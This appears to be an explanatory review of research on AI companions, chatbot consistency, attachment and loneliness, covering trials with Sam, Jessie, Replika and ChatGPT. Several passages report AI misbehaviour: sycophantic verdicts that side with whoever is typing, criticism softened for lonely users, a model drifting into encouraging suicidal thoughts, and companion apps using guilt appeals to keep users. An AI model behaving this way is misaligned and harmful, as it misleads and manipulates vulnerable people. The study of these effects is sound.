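# Does Consistent AI Behavior Help or Harm People with Unstable Relationships?

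## What consistent behavior means, and whose relationships are unstable

People talk with chatbots, AI companions and social robots in ordinary language. General chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. AI companions such as Replika use similar technology to offer an ongoing relationship with one character, and social robots also have a body. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion at least once.

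AI systems are available at any hour, rarely respond impatiently, and treat similar situations in similar ways. Few friends or parents are this consistent, and attachment theory gives a reason to think consistency matters. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. *Ghosts from the Nursery*, a paper on mothers' mental health, explains that children learn from a caregiver's behavior whether they can rely on that person. Consistently responsive care typically leads to a secure bond. Inconsistent or intrusive care tends to leave a child anxious about being abandoned, and consistently unresponsive care is associated with keeping others at a distance.

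This leads to the hope that a consistent AI could give adults some of the reliability they lacked as children, and to the worry that they will find AI so much easier than people that they stop bothering with people. Both assume that attachment theory, which began with infants, also applies to adults using AI. Whether consistency helps also depends on which behavior stays the same, since a parent who never comes when the child cries is consistent too.

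### Five kinds of consistency

Consistency in an AI system can mean at least five things. The first is constant availability, meaning that the system answers whenever the user writes. The second is a predictable manner, with the same tone, patience and character across exchanges, even when the user is upset. The third is applying the same standards to the same facts, so that the system's verdict on a quarrel doesn't depend on who is telling the story. The fourth is unvarying approval, or siding with the user whatever happened. The fifth is continuity, or staying recognizably the same over months despite the system's limited memory and its developer's updates.

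A chatbot can be consistent in speed and tone but inconsistent in its judgment. In an invented example, Mara's sister cancels dinner an hour beforehand because her child has a fever, and Mara texts her never to call again. At three in the morning, Mara tells a chatbot the whole story, including the fever. It replies within seconds, in its usual warm tone, that she is right to protect herself from people who let her down. The next day, the sister gives the same chatbot the same facts from her side. It replies just as quickly and warmly that nobody should have to put up with a message like Mara's.

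The assistant was consistent in its availability, manner and approval, but not in its standards, because who it judged to be in the wrong depended on who was typing. One night is too short to test continuity, which would become an issue months later if the developer replaced the underlying model and Mara found the assistant brisk and unfamiliar under the same name.

The chatbot in this story is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. It could have been kind without agreeing, by writing to Mara that the cancellation understandably hurt, and that her text was still harsher than a sick child deserved. The first half of that reply is validation, which means telling someone that a feeling makes sense in context without endorsing what they did about it. The whole reply is nonjudgmental because it disagrees with Mara without condemning her. The chatbot could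 also tell the sister the same thing without contradicting itself.

Real products behave somewhat like the one in the story. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They gave each conflict to four chatbots twice, once as told by the person the forum had cleared and once from the side of the person at fault. On the consumer websites, the chatbots told both people that they weren't at fault in about 21% (Gemini) to 45% (ChatGPT) of the pairs. These rates are probably a little high, because in some conflicts neither person is at fault, and the chatbots had to give a one-word verdict that didn't let them say so.

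Klem and Peters ran every prompt three times in fresh conversations and got the same result all three times for 91.4% of the pairs. If each result had been an independent draw at the model's overall rate, all three would have matched only about a third of the time. The chatbots were therefore inconsistent on mostly the same quarrels each time.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested for the same weakness without needing a second party to the quarrel. They asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator" in 200 posts from that forum, then sent each model the same posts as if the user had written them. Between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical verdicts, depending on the model, disappeared when the narrator became the user. Part of that drop may come from the set-up, since the first prompt included a request for comment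 and the second contained no request.

That objection doesn't apply to their next result, which compares user-facing replies with each other. When Li and colleagues let the models know how the user had been feeling lately, most models held back more criticism, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. For Gemini, the increase on these posts was 17 to 25 percentage points. The models often became vague instead of openly agreeing. If this carries over to newer models, a lonely user gets a less reliable standard than a cheerful one.

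An AI's manner can also be less stable than it looks. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The researchers had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the pattern of activity inside the network for each. The patterns differed mainly in how close the role was to the model's default character as a helpful assistant, so the researchers could measure how far a model moved from that default at each turn of a conversation. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near it. Emotional disclosures moved them away, as did pressing them about their own nature. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the internal activity within its normal range reduced the harmful replies. All three models are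 older than today's leading products, so the size of the drift may not carry over, but it occurred in emotional conversations, where people would most want a steady partner.

Whether an AI companion stays the same depends mostly on the company that runs it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when 19 platforms altered, restricted or shut down an AI that people had an ongoing relationship with. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately in the related Reddit communities. The list leans toward bad cases, because changes that didn't completely cut off access were included only if a negative reaction was documented. Still, on several measures, the increases were larger when the change disrupted more of what users had done with the companion.

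Continuity also depends partly on the user's perception. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people treat an update as a loss when it changes so many of the features by which they recognize the companion that it no longer fits their existing picture of it. The idea is untested so far, but it would explain why some updates draw no comment while others cause mourning.

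The five kinds of consistency can conflict. For example, an update that trains an AI companion to stop flattering users gives it better standards but breaks its continuity.

### Unstable, insecure, lonely

The phrase "people with unstable relationships" is just as vague. It best fits people with borderline personality disorder. Zimmerman's *Borderline Personality Disorder (BPD)* lists nine diagnostic features from the American psychiatric manual, including intense relationships that swing between idealizing and devaluing the other person. A diagnosis requires five of the nine, so some patients will not have that feature. Zimmerman puts the median estimate of the disorder's prevalence in the United States at 2.7%.

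Insecure attachment is much more common, and it isn't a diagnosis. Psychologists measure it in adults on two scales. Attachment anxiety is a lasting fear of rejection or abandonment, with a strong need for reassurance. Attachment avoidance is a lasting discomfort with closeness and with depending on others. A typical anxiety item, from the questionnaire in *Attachment-related perceptions of life events*, is "I'm afraid that other people may abandon me". People score higher on avoidance if they disagree that it helps to turn to others in times of need. In that paper's sample, the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of .13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A person can score high on both, one or neither, and low scores on both count as secure attachment.

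According to *Temporal Dynamics Between State Attachment Security, Avoidance, and Anxiety*, the anxiety and avoidance scales both reflect trouble trusting that others will be there, but people cope with it in opposite ways. Those high in anxiety amplify their distress and seek reassurance. Those high in avoidance play down what they feel and rely on themselves. An AI that always answers could therefore affect the two groups quite differently. It might calm anxious people, or it might supply them with endless reassurance. It might give avoidant people a low-stakes way to try confiding in someone, or another reason not to confide in anyone.

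Insecurely attached people certainly have strained relationships, and calling those relationships "often unstable" seems fair, though plenty of insecure people stay in unhappy ones. Lefebvre, Brassard and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Communication in Romantic Attachment and Relationship Satisfaction*, followed 263 Canadian couples for a year. Insecurity at the start was associated with more quarrels in which one partner presses and the other withdraws, or both press, and, through these quarrels, with lower satisfaction for both partners at the end. But the couples had been together for 7.8 years on average, and any who separated left the study, so it provides little evidence about relationships that end. The literature summary in *The Link between Attachment Style and Self-Reported Olfactory Ability*, a paper mainly about the sense of smell, reports both shorter relationships and more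 distress among insecurely attached people.

Loneliness, social anxiety and autism are different again. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less connection than one wants. People can feel it even if they are married and have a busy job, and being alone doesn't always cause it. The usual measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which dates from 1978. In its 20-item form, people rate statements such as "I lack companionship" from 1 (never) to 4 (often), for a total between 20 and 80. Researchers reverse the points for positively worded statements. There are also shorter versions, and scores from different versions can't be compared without conversion.

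Lonely, socially anxious and autistic people can all have stable relationships. Lonely people have few relationships, but those few may last. Social anxiety is a lasting fear of other people's judgment, which makes relationships frightening and leads many who have it to avoid the situations they fear. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication, among other things. Conversation between autistic and non-autistic people can take a lot of effort on both sides, but an autistic man may still have had the same two friends for thirty years.

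Most of the research on consistent AI has recruited lonely, socially anxious or autistic people. The evidence on borderline personality disorder is thinner, and some of it comes from interviews, such as those in *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026). These groups would need different things from an AI, so good results with lonely students are weak evidence about people with unstable relationships. A lonely student may need more company, or the courage to look for it. Someone who breaks off friendships over a cancelled dinner has to learn to cope with other people's lapses, and it isn't obvious that an AI with no lapses can teach this.

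### Practice for people, or a replacement for them

There are two competing hypotheses about what happens next. The first is skill transfer, in which people use with others what they practiced with the chatbot. For example, Mara practices telling the chatbot that she's hurt without attacking anyone, gets it wrong a few times without consequences, and then says it to her sister. The second is substitution, in which contact with the chatbot replaces contact or practice with people. In that case, Mara feels better after the chat and doesn't call her sister.

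De Freitas describes several ways AI companions could replace human contact. A person may have had enough company for the day, or may come to prefer a partner without human unpredictability. Some companion apps also produce guilt appeals when a user tries to leave. These appeals draw on the urge to look after someone, and can divert care from friends and family to the app. The teenage survey that De Freitas cites could support both hypotheses, since 18% used AI companions to practice social interactions and a third had chosen one over a real person for a conversation about something important. The survey doesn't show what the practice led to, or whether the real person would have been any help.

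Transfer and substitution both predict that the user will feel better while the machine is available, so a good mood in the second week is poor evidence for either. The predictions differ once the user loses access. If skills have transferred, loneliness should stay below its starting level, and contact with other people should hold steady or grow. If the machine was a substitute, the relief should end when access does, and anyone who let friendships lapse in the meantime should end up worse off than at the start. A return to the starting point would suggest that the machine gave only temporary comfort.

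Distress at losing a chatbot doesn't settle whether it helped or harmed the user, since people also miss good teachers. The Reddit reactions that Do and colleagues measured show that users had a bond, but not whether they had also become better at being with people. Who ends the relationship probably matters too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of AI companion communities, found more closure among users who had ended the relationship themselves than among those who lost it to an update or a shutdown. A study that cuts people off without warning would therefore partly measure the shock of the sudden loss.

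Users' own accounts hint at substitution. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and inferred from the text the companion's role and the harm the writer described. Disruption of offline relationships and goals came up more often when the companion acted as a coach or guardian than when it acted as a romantic partner. This fits poorly with the transfer hypothesis, under which coaches should be the most likely to help. But people who post about their AI companion are an unusual group, and nobody verified their accounts.

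### What a trial can and can't separate

Randomized trials provide better evidence because researchers assign people to conditions by chance. This tends to balance traits such as shyness, recent divorce and cheerfulness across the groups, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition, within a margin of error. Trials in this field often use a waitlist control, a comparison group that receives the treatment only after the study ends.

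In an imaginary trial, 200 lonely students average 50 on the UCLA loneliness scale. Half of them get a chatbot for a month and half go on a waitlist. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 44 and the waitlist group 48. The chatbot group improved by 6 points, but the chatbot accounts for only 4 of them. The other 2 would have come anyway, perhaps because people tend to sign up for studies when they feel at their worst.

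Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much students' scores vary. The effect size d accounts for this by dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of scores. If the standard deviation is 10, d is 4 divided by 10, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.4 means that about 66% of the chatbot group are less lonely than the average student on the waitlist, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. With 60 students instead of 200, it would include zero.

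Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. Students who get a chatbot also get attention, a daily routine and the expectation of feeling better, while the others know that they're waiting. If a third group had kept a diary and also come down to 44, having something to do each evening would explain the 4 points.

*The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) reviews two trials of therapy chatbots. In one, 210 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had larger reductions in symptoms after a month with a chatbot than a waitlist group had. The other trial, with 60 participants, had similar results, and 93% of its chatbot group entered treatment within three months, against 70% of the controls. This suggests that the chatbot didn't take the place of other people, at least where professional help is concerned. But participants and staff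 in both trials knew who had been given the chatbot, and neither trial compared it with human therapy.

A third trial in the same review did compare a chatbot with therapists, among 104 women with anxiety disorders living in conflict zones. Both groups improved, but the women who saw therapists improved more. The trial had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in both groups came from the passing of time.

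None of these designs isolates consistency, because a chatbot differs from a waitlist, a diary or a therapist in many other ways. To test it, researchers would have to give everyone a chatbot and vary only its consistency, for instance whether its verdict on a quarrel changes depending on who tells the story, and then count how often participants called their family.

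## Lonely students: two weeks with a chatbot, a stranger or a diary

Students in their first semester have just left most of their friends and family and haven't had time to make new friends, which makes them a convenient group for studying loneliness. Ruo-Ning Li, a social psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), wanted to know whether a chatbot could help them. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 296 of these students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-semester student they didn't know, some chatted with an AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. Li published the trial in a psychology journal in 2026 with Dunigan Folk, Abhay Singh, Lyle Ungar and Elizabeth Dunn.

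UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* also gives the number as 296, but doesn't say whether that counts all the students randomized or only those whose answers the researchers analyzed, so the dropout rate is unclear.

Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* quotes some of Sam's instructions, which describe a "friendly, positive, and supportive AI friend" that pays close attention to the student and responds with empathy. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that the intended character was like a perfect roommate who always listens and doesn't judge. Sam also had a memory, so it could bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned three days earlier. Sam was therefore always available and predictable, and it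 offered some continuity for at least two weeks.

The students had to send at least one meaningful message a day, and most sent far more. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports an average of eight to ten a day for both the students texting Sam and those texting a stranger, while Li told Hepburn it was more than ten.

The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a peer and by about 2% in both the chatbot and diary groups. Only the peer group's drop was statistically significant. For a student who started at 40 on the 20-item form, these percentages would mean a drop of 3.6 points with a peer and 0.8 points with the chatbot or the diary.

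Loneliness fell just as much among the students who kept a diary, so the 2% drop is not evidence that talking to Sam helped. Both groups logged in to the same app every day, answered the same daily survey and got two weeks further into the semester, which may explain the drop.

A one-sentence diary takes much less time than ten messages, so the two tasks weren't perfectly matched. This makes the loneliness result more convincing, since students spent more time with Sam and Sam still did no better. The study could still have missed a small benefit. With roughly 100 students in each group, the margin of error on a comparison is nearly ±0.3 in effect size (d).

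Students who chatted with Sam or a peer reported less negative mood than the diarists, but the difference in time weakens this comparison, because any absorbing activity might have done the same. Positive mood and the sense of isolation improved only in the peer group. Li described Sam to Hepburn as a "digital painkiller", which eases the symptom for a while without treating the cause.

To check whether Sam was a worse friend than its instructions called for, Li's team had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam's messages scored well above the students' for empathy and engagement. Barratt (2026) doubts that these ratings are valid, and a language model may well prefer the style of another model from the same company. The students' own ratings are stronger evidence. Barratt reports that those who talked to Sam felt as close to it as others did to their human partners, so a lack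 of closeness doesn't explain why they stayed lonely.

After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the peer group continued, compared with 14% of the Sam group (13% in Barratt's account) and 3% of the diarists. The students hadn't sought out an AI companion, so their lack of interest is weak evidence about people who have. But it suggests that not everyone who tries a tireless, supportive chatbot quickly gets hooked.

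### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion, mostly by measuring loneliness sooner. In one experiment, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had online workers rate how lonely they felt, spend 15 minutes on one activity, and rate their loneliness again. The chatbot was called Jessie and ran on a version of GPT-3, with instructions describing a companion who "can talk nonstop for hours". The researchers told some participants that Jessie was a person, and counted only the 37% who believed it. Loneliness changed as follows, on a scale up to 100:

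| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues concluded from these results that an AI companion relieves loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person". Loneliness did fall by nearly the same amount in both groups, but the groups were small. Going by the averages and test statistics in the paper, talking to the person could have reduced loneliness by about seven points more than talking to Jessie, or about six points less. The experiment therefore didn't detect a difference between them, but that doesn't show they work equally well.

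The table also leaves out about half of the 601 recruits because they failed a question about what the survey had asked them, but the researchers got similar results when they included these people.

The second experiment lasted a week and began with 1,072 adults. One group chatted for 15 minutes a day with an upgraded Jessie that used GPT-4 and had a memory of earlier conversations. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day, and a third group predicted how such a week would go. All seven days were completed by 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group.

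Averaged over the week, the chatbot group's loneliness score was 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a small effect (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and then stayed about the same size, so people didn't tire of Jessie within the week. The relief didn't build up either. Before a session, people were on average about as lonely as the control group, which had no chatbot and averaged 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five.

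Loneliness gradually fell in both groups, and the gap between them didn't widen. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins themselves may have felt caring. If so, some of the benefit people attribute to a companion app could come simply from being asked every day how they are.

The published paper words its conclusion more carefully than the draft. In the 2024 abstract, the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, says it "consistently provides momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the numbers better.

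### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues thought that 15 minutes with Jessie helped mainly because people felt heard, meaning they felt that the other party had understood them and taken in what they said with attention, empathy and respect. They tested this on 1,381 people with three chatbots that ran on the same GPT-4 model with different instructions. The first was Jessie, and the second was a general assistant that helped with any topic in formal, unemotional language. The third did only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, and declined other requests.

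Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1, while the limited chatbot made no difference. Participants also rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", giving Jessie an average of 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. Jessie's advantage over the assistant was 6.6 points, and feeling heard accounted for about 6 of them. The chatbot's apparent competence, for instance at keeping track of the conversation, mattered much less.

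That is decent evidence that a chatbot's warmth relieves loneliness, because the researchers randomly assigned who got the warm one. It is weaker evidence that warmth helps by making people feel heard. The researchers varied the instructions, not how heard participants felt, and participants rated feeling heard and loneliness in the same sitting. Someone who had enjoyed the chat might have answered both sets of questions more favorably.

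Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, reports that Jessie also did better than journaling, which involves disclosure without a listener, and better than YouTube, which provides distraction. So having a listener seems to help people feel better than disclosure or distraction alone, at least for the next few minutes.

Sam was instructed to listen and validate, so it should have been good at making people feel heard, and the students who talked to it did feel close to it. But their loneliness didn't fall any further than that of the students who kept a diary. Feeling heard may be enough for relief after a chat but not for a lasting change. The psychologist Nicholas Epley makes a related point in Fortune (2026), arguing that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of "being known by another person".

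### Three weeks of Replika or word games

A third trial, Guingrich and Graziano's (2025) *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran for longer and used a commercial companion, Replika. It randomized 183 adults and analyzed the 155 who finished. Of those 155, 78 chatted with Replika and 77 played *New York Times* word games such as Wordle and Connections, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games are a sensible control because, like the chatbot, they are a solitary daily activity with words on a screen, with similar rewards and subscription adverts.

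Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done their task, and both groups did it about 6.6 days a week. Low use, a common explanation for disappointing app trials, therefore doesn't explain this result.

Loneliness didn't differ between the groups at any point. Neither did social health, which the researchers measured with questions about friendships, family and belonging. This counts against both skill transfer and substitution, at least at ten minutes a day for three weeks. With 155 people, though, the margin of error is about 0.3, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit or harm.

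The groups did differ in one way. After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against about 1.5 for the word-game players. The difference was gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a desire to connect with other people, which would ease concerns that chatbots replace human contact. But the items were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and didn't specify from whom, so some participants may have wanted more time with Replika.

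The researchers were mainly interested in anthropomorphism, or how far people see a chatbot as humanlike. They asked participants, for example, whether Replika could feel pain or love and whether it was conscious of itself. People who began with a stronger desire to connect tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of .40). Those who saw it as more humanlike tended to report larger effects on their social life (.52), mostly positive. Loneliness at the start didn't predict how humanlike Replika seemed.

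These results don't show that a chatbot helps people who see it as humanlike. The people who saw Replika as most humanlike thought it had helped their relationships, but they didn't score higher or lower on the separate measure of social health. Some of the link between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting benefits may also come from a habit of giving high ratings, since word-game players who attributed more of a mind to their games also reported larger social effects from them (.33).

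Anthropomorphism could still matter for people with unstable relationships. Guingrich and Graziano cite earlier research in which attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. If that holds for chatbots, an average over ordinary adults might hide stronger reactions in people who fear abandonment. But the trial offers little support for this. The 31 chatbot users with the most signs of vulnerability, such as low self-esteem and mental health problems, reported no larger social effects than the rest.

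In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of those from the group that played Wordle and similar word games.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree mostly because they asked about loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt minutes after a chat. Li, like Guingrich and Graziano, asked about loneliness in general, after weeks of chats. The results are compatible if a chat brings relief that wears off before the next one, and the week-long data from De Freitas and colleagues seem to fit that pattern. Li also accepts the short-term finding, telling 404 Media that making people happy for a moment "is not that hard" and that people do feel better if you ask them straight after the interaction.

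The choice of control explains less. Doing nothing for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so any activity would look good next to it, but Jessie also reduced loneliness from its starting level. The journaling results seem to conflict, since Jessie did better than journaling and Sam only matched it, but the timing again differs. Jessie was compared with journaling right after the activity, and Sam after two weeks.

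The samples also differ. Li's students had a campus full of possible friends, and Petrova notes that most of them weren't very lonely at the start. De Freitas and colleagues recruited adults online, averaging about 40 years old, and Sasin reports that the loneliest gained the most. Some of that extra gain is probably a statistical artifact, because people who rate their loneliness unusually high tend to give a more ordinary rating the next time, whatever happens in between.

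But differences between students and other adults can't be the whole explanation. Guingrich and Graziano also recruited adults online, with an average age of 34, and found no change over three weeks. And the students who texted a peer improved even though their loneliness was low at the start.

None of the three teams set out to recruit people who were severely lonely or isolated. Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC trial, told UBC News that AI companions might be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. That remains possible, since a housebound widower can't go next door for company as a student can.

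The quality of the chatbots doesn't explain the pattern either. Jessie brought relief even though it ran on GPT-3, the oldest model in any of these trials. Today's chatbots are much better than all of those tested and might have a more lasting effect. But lack of warmth can't have been the students' complaint about Sam.

The stranger may have helped when Sam didn't because the stranger was a potential friend. About a third of the peer group exchanged contact details, and a fellow student can bring someone along to a game night or a study group. Petrova points out that the pairs had also met briefly in person before they started texting, which nobody could do with Sam. The online workers who chatted with each other for 15 minutes had no such prospects, and in their case talking to a person did no better than talking to the chatbot.

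Li's preferred explanation is reciprocity. She argues that people feel they matter when they can look after someone else, and in the ratings of the conversations, students showed less empathy toward Sam than toward their human partners. This is plausible, but the ratings also fit the other explanation, because people make more effort with someone they might see again. Pairing students with peers at a university on another continent would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the benefit remained, the prospect of a nearby friend couldn't be the main cause.

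These explanations all concern what a person offers and a chatbot lacks. They don't address whether Sam's consistency helped or hurt, and none of the three teams varied consistency. Everyone who got a chatbot got a patient one that was always available. The closest test compared Jessie with two colder chatbots, but it varied warmth. The most predictable of the three was surely the one that would discuss only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, and it did not relieve loneliness.

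The students' human partners were presumably the least consistent, since some must have replied late or forgotten details such as the barbecue. They still reduced loneliness more than Sam did over the two weeks, so a partner can ease loneliness without being as reliable as Sam. This doesn't mean Sam would have helped more if it had been less reliable, because a forgetful chatbot still couldn't spend time with the students in person.

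## Longer chatbot use and time spent with other people

Substitution means that people see less of each other because a chatbot is available. The trials of Sam, Jessie and Replika mostly measured feelings rather than behavior, and the assigned tasks lasted three weeks at most. Other researchers have followed people for a month or a year and asked how long they spent with others and how many dinners they ate alone.

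### A month with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about anything, a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or an impersonal topic each day (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). This made nine groups of about 109 people.

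The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* found that neither the mode nor the type of conversation made a detectable difference to loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or compulsive use. The first version, from March 2025, reported small advantages for the two voices after comparing people who had chatted for the same number of minutes. Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, but not to a length of time, and they chatted longer with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day) than by text (4.4 minutes). Someone who typed for six minutes a day was probably keener to chat than someone who talked for six minutes, so the comparison lost some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

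According to an automated classifier, about 23% of ChatGPT's messages in text mode reminded users of the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested a social activity. Both kinds of message were rarer in the voice modes, but the text group didn't spend measurably more time with other people.

In all nine groups, people who chatted longer tended to end the month lonelier, with less human contact and more dependence on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so something else may explain the link. The adjustment accounts for people who were lonely from the start, but not for those who became lonely during the study. If a man's girlfriend moves out in week two, he may chat more in week three and report more loneliness in week four without the chatbot having contributed to either.

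The trial offers one weak check on this. The groups whose chatbot had a voice chatted longer than the text group, so if extra minutes caused the harm, they should have ended up slightly worse off, but they didn't. However, the gap was less than two minutes a day, and the average participant chatted for only about five minutes a day, or two and a half hours over the month. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. We therefore can't learn much from the trial about people who spend their evenings with an AI companion.

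The study by Fang and colleagues also had no group without AI. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both. Random assignment let them compare nine ways of using ChatGPT with each other, but the comparison would look the same whether all nine were equally harmful or equally helpful.

The same gap affects a finding that seems relevant to insecure attachment. In the first version, people who scored higher on an adult attachment scale and people who tended to avoid their own emotions were lonelier at the end than others who had started out equally lonely. ChatGPT may have made them lonelier, or they may have ended the month just as lonely without it.

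### A control group that carried on as usual

In an experiment in France, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) assigned some people to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual, which provided the comparison that Fang and colleagues lacked. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a sample of 12,365 adults, split in half. Fréget and colleagues had written their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, in January 2026, which left them less room to pick favorable outcomes afterwards.

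The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and lower in mood than the control group. They found the conversations pleasant, but they ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. Because participants were randomly assigned to have the conversations, existing loneliness can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can reduce human contact.

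The French effect could be real and still far too small to have shown up in the trials of Sam and Replika, in which loneliness didn't rise compared with keeping a diary or playing word games. Those trials were small, whereas with more than 12,000 people, researchers can detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations.

It is less clear that the AI caused it. Participants had to find something personal to talk about every day for four weeks, whether or not anything was on their minds. Dwelling on one's life every evening might lower a person's mood even without AI, and a third group that kept a personal diary would have shown whether it does. Fréget's guess, which he gave to Osmonbekov, is that a conversation with AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", making the person less inclined to go out or call someone. If he is right, unvarying approval is partly to blame.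 Mara's chatbot reinforced her grievance at three in the morning, and one that applied the same standards to both sisters might have led her to call her sister.

### Following users for a year

A month is also too short for much of a habit to form. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who both worked on the trial with Sam, followed more than 2,000 adults over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Participants used chatbots as much or as little as they liked. They lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and each answered up to four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

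Repeated surveys let researchers look at whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. Folk and Dunn found some support for both directions, but on different measures. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots went on to feel lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

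Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that it is "very intuitive" that lonely people turn to AI, and that the reverse is more surprising and important. The evidence for the reverse is weaker because it depends on one question. However, a broad measure changes slowly and could miss a real effect within a year. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

Knowing which change came first doesn't rule out a common cause. Suppose a woman loses her job in April. She starts chatting with an AI that week because she is at home all day, and by August she feels lonely because her old colleagues have stopped calling. Her chatbot use rose before her loneliness did, but losing her job caused both.

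Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, and 244 of them also donated their chat transcripts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarizes the results, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Fewer than 12% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service. But about half described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner, and more than 80% of the donated chats revolved around emotional and social support. Researchers who only ask people why they use a chatbot will therefore miss many people who use it for companionship.

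At first sight, heavier users reported higher well-being overall, especially if they found the chats meaningful. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavy use was associated with lower well-being, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the chatbot. People who disclosed more sensitive matters to the chatbot also tended to feel worse, whereas confiding in another person is usually associated with feeling better.

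The Stanford researchers surveyed each participant only once, so they could not tell cause from effect. Someone who already has few friends and has had a terrible year has good reason to spend hours with a chatbot and confide in it a great deal. Their preprint, Yutong Zhang's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), concludes only that the association "depends on how chatbots are used and users' offline social environments".

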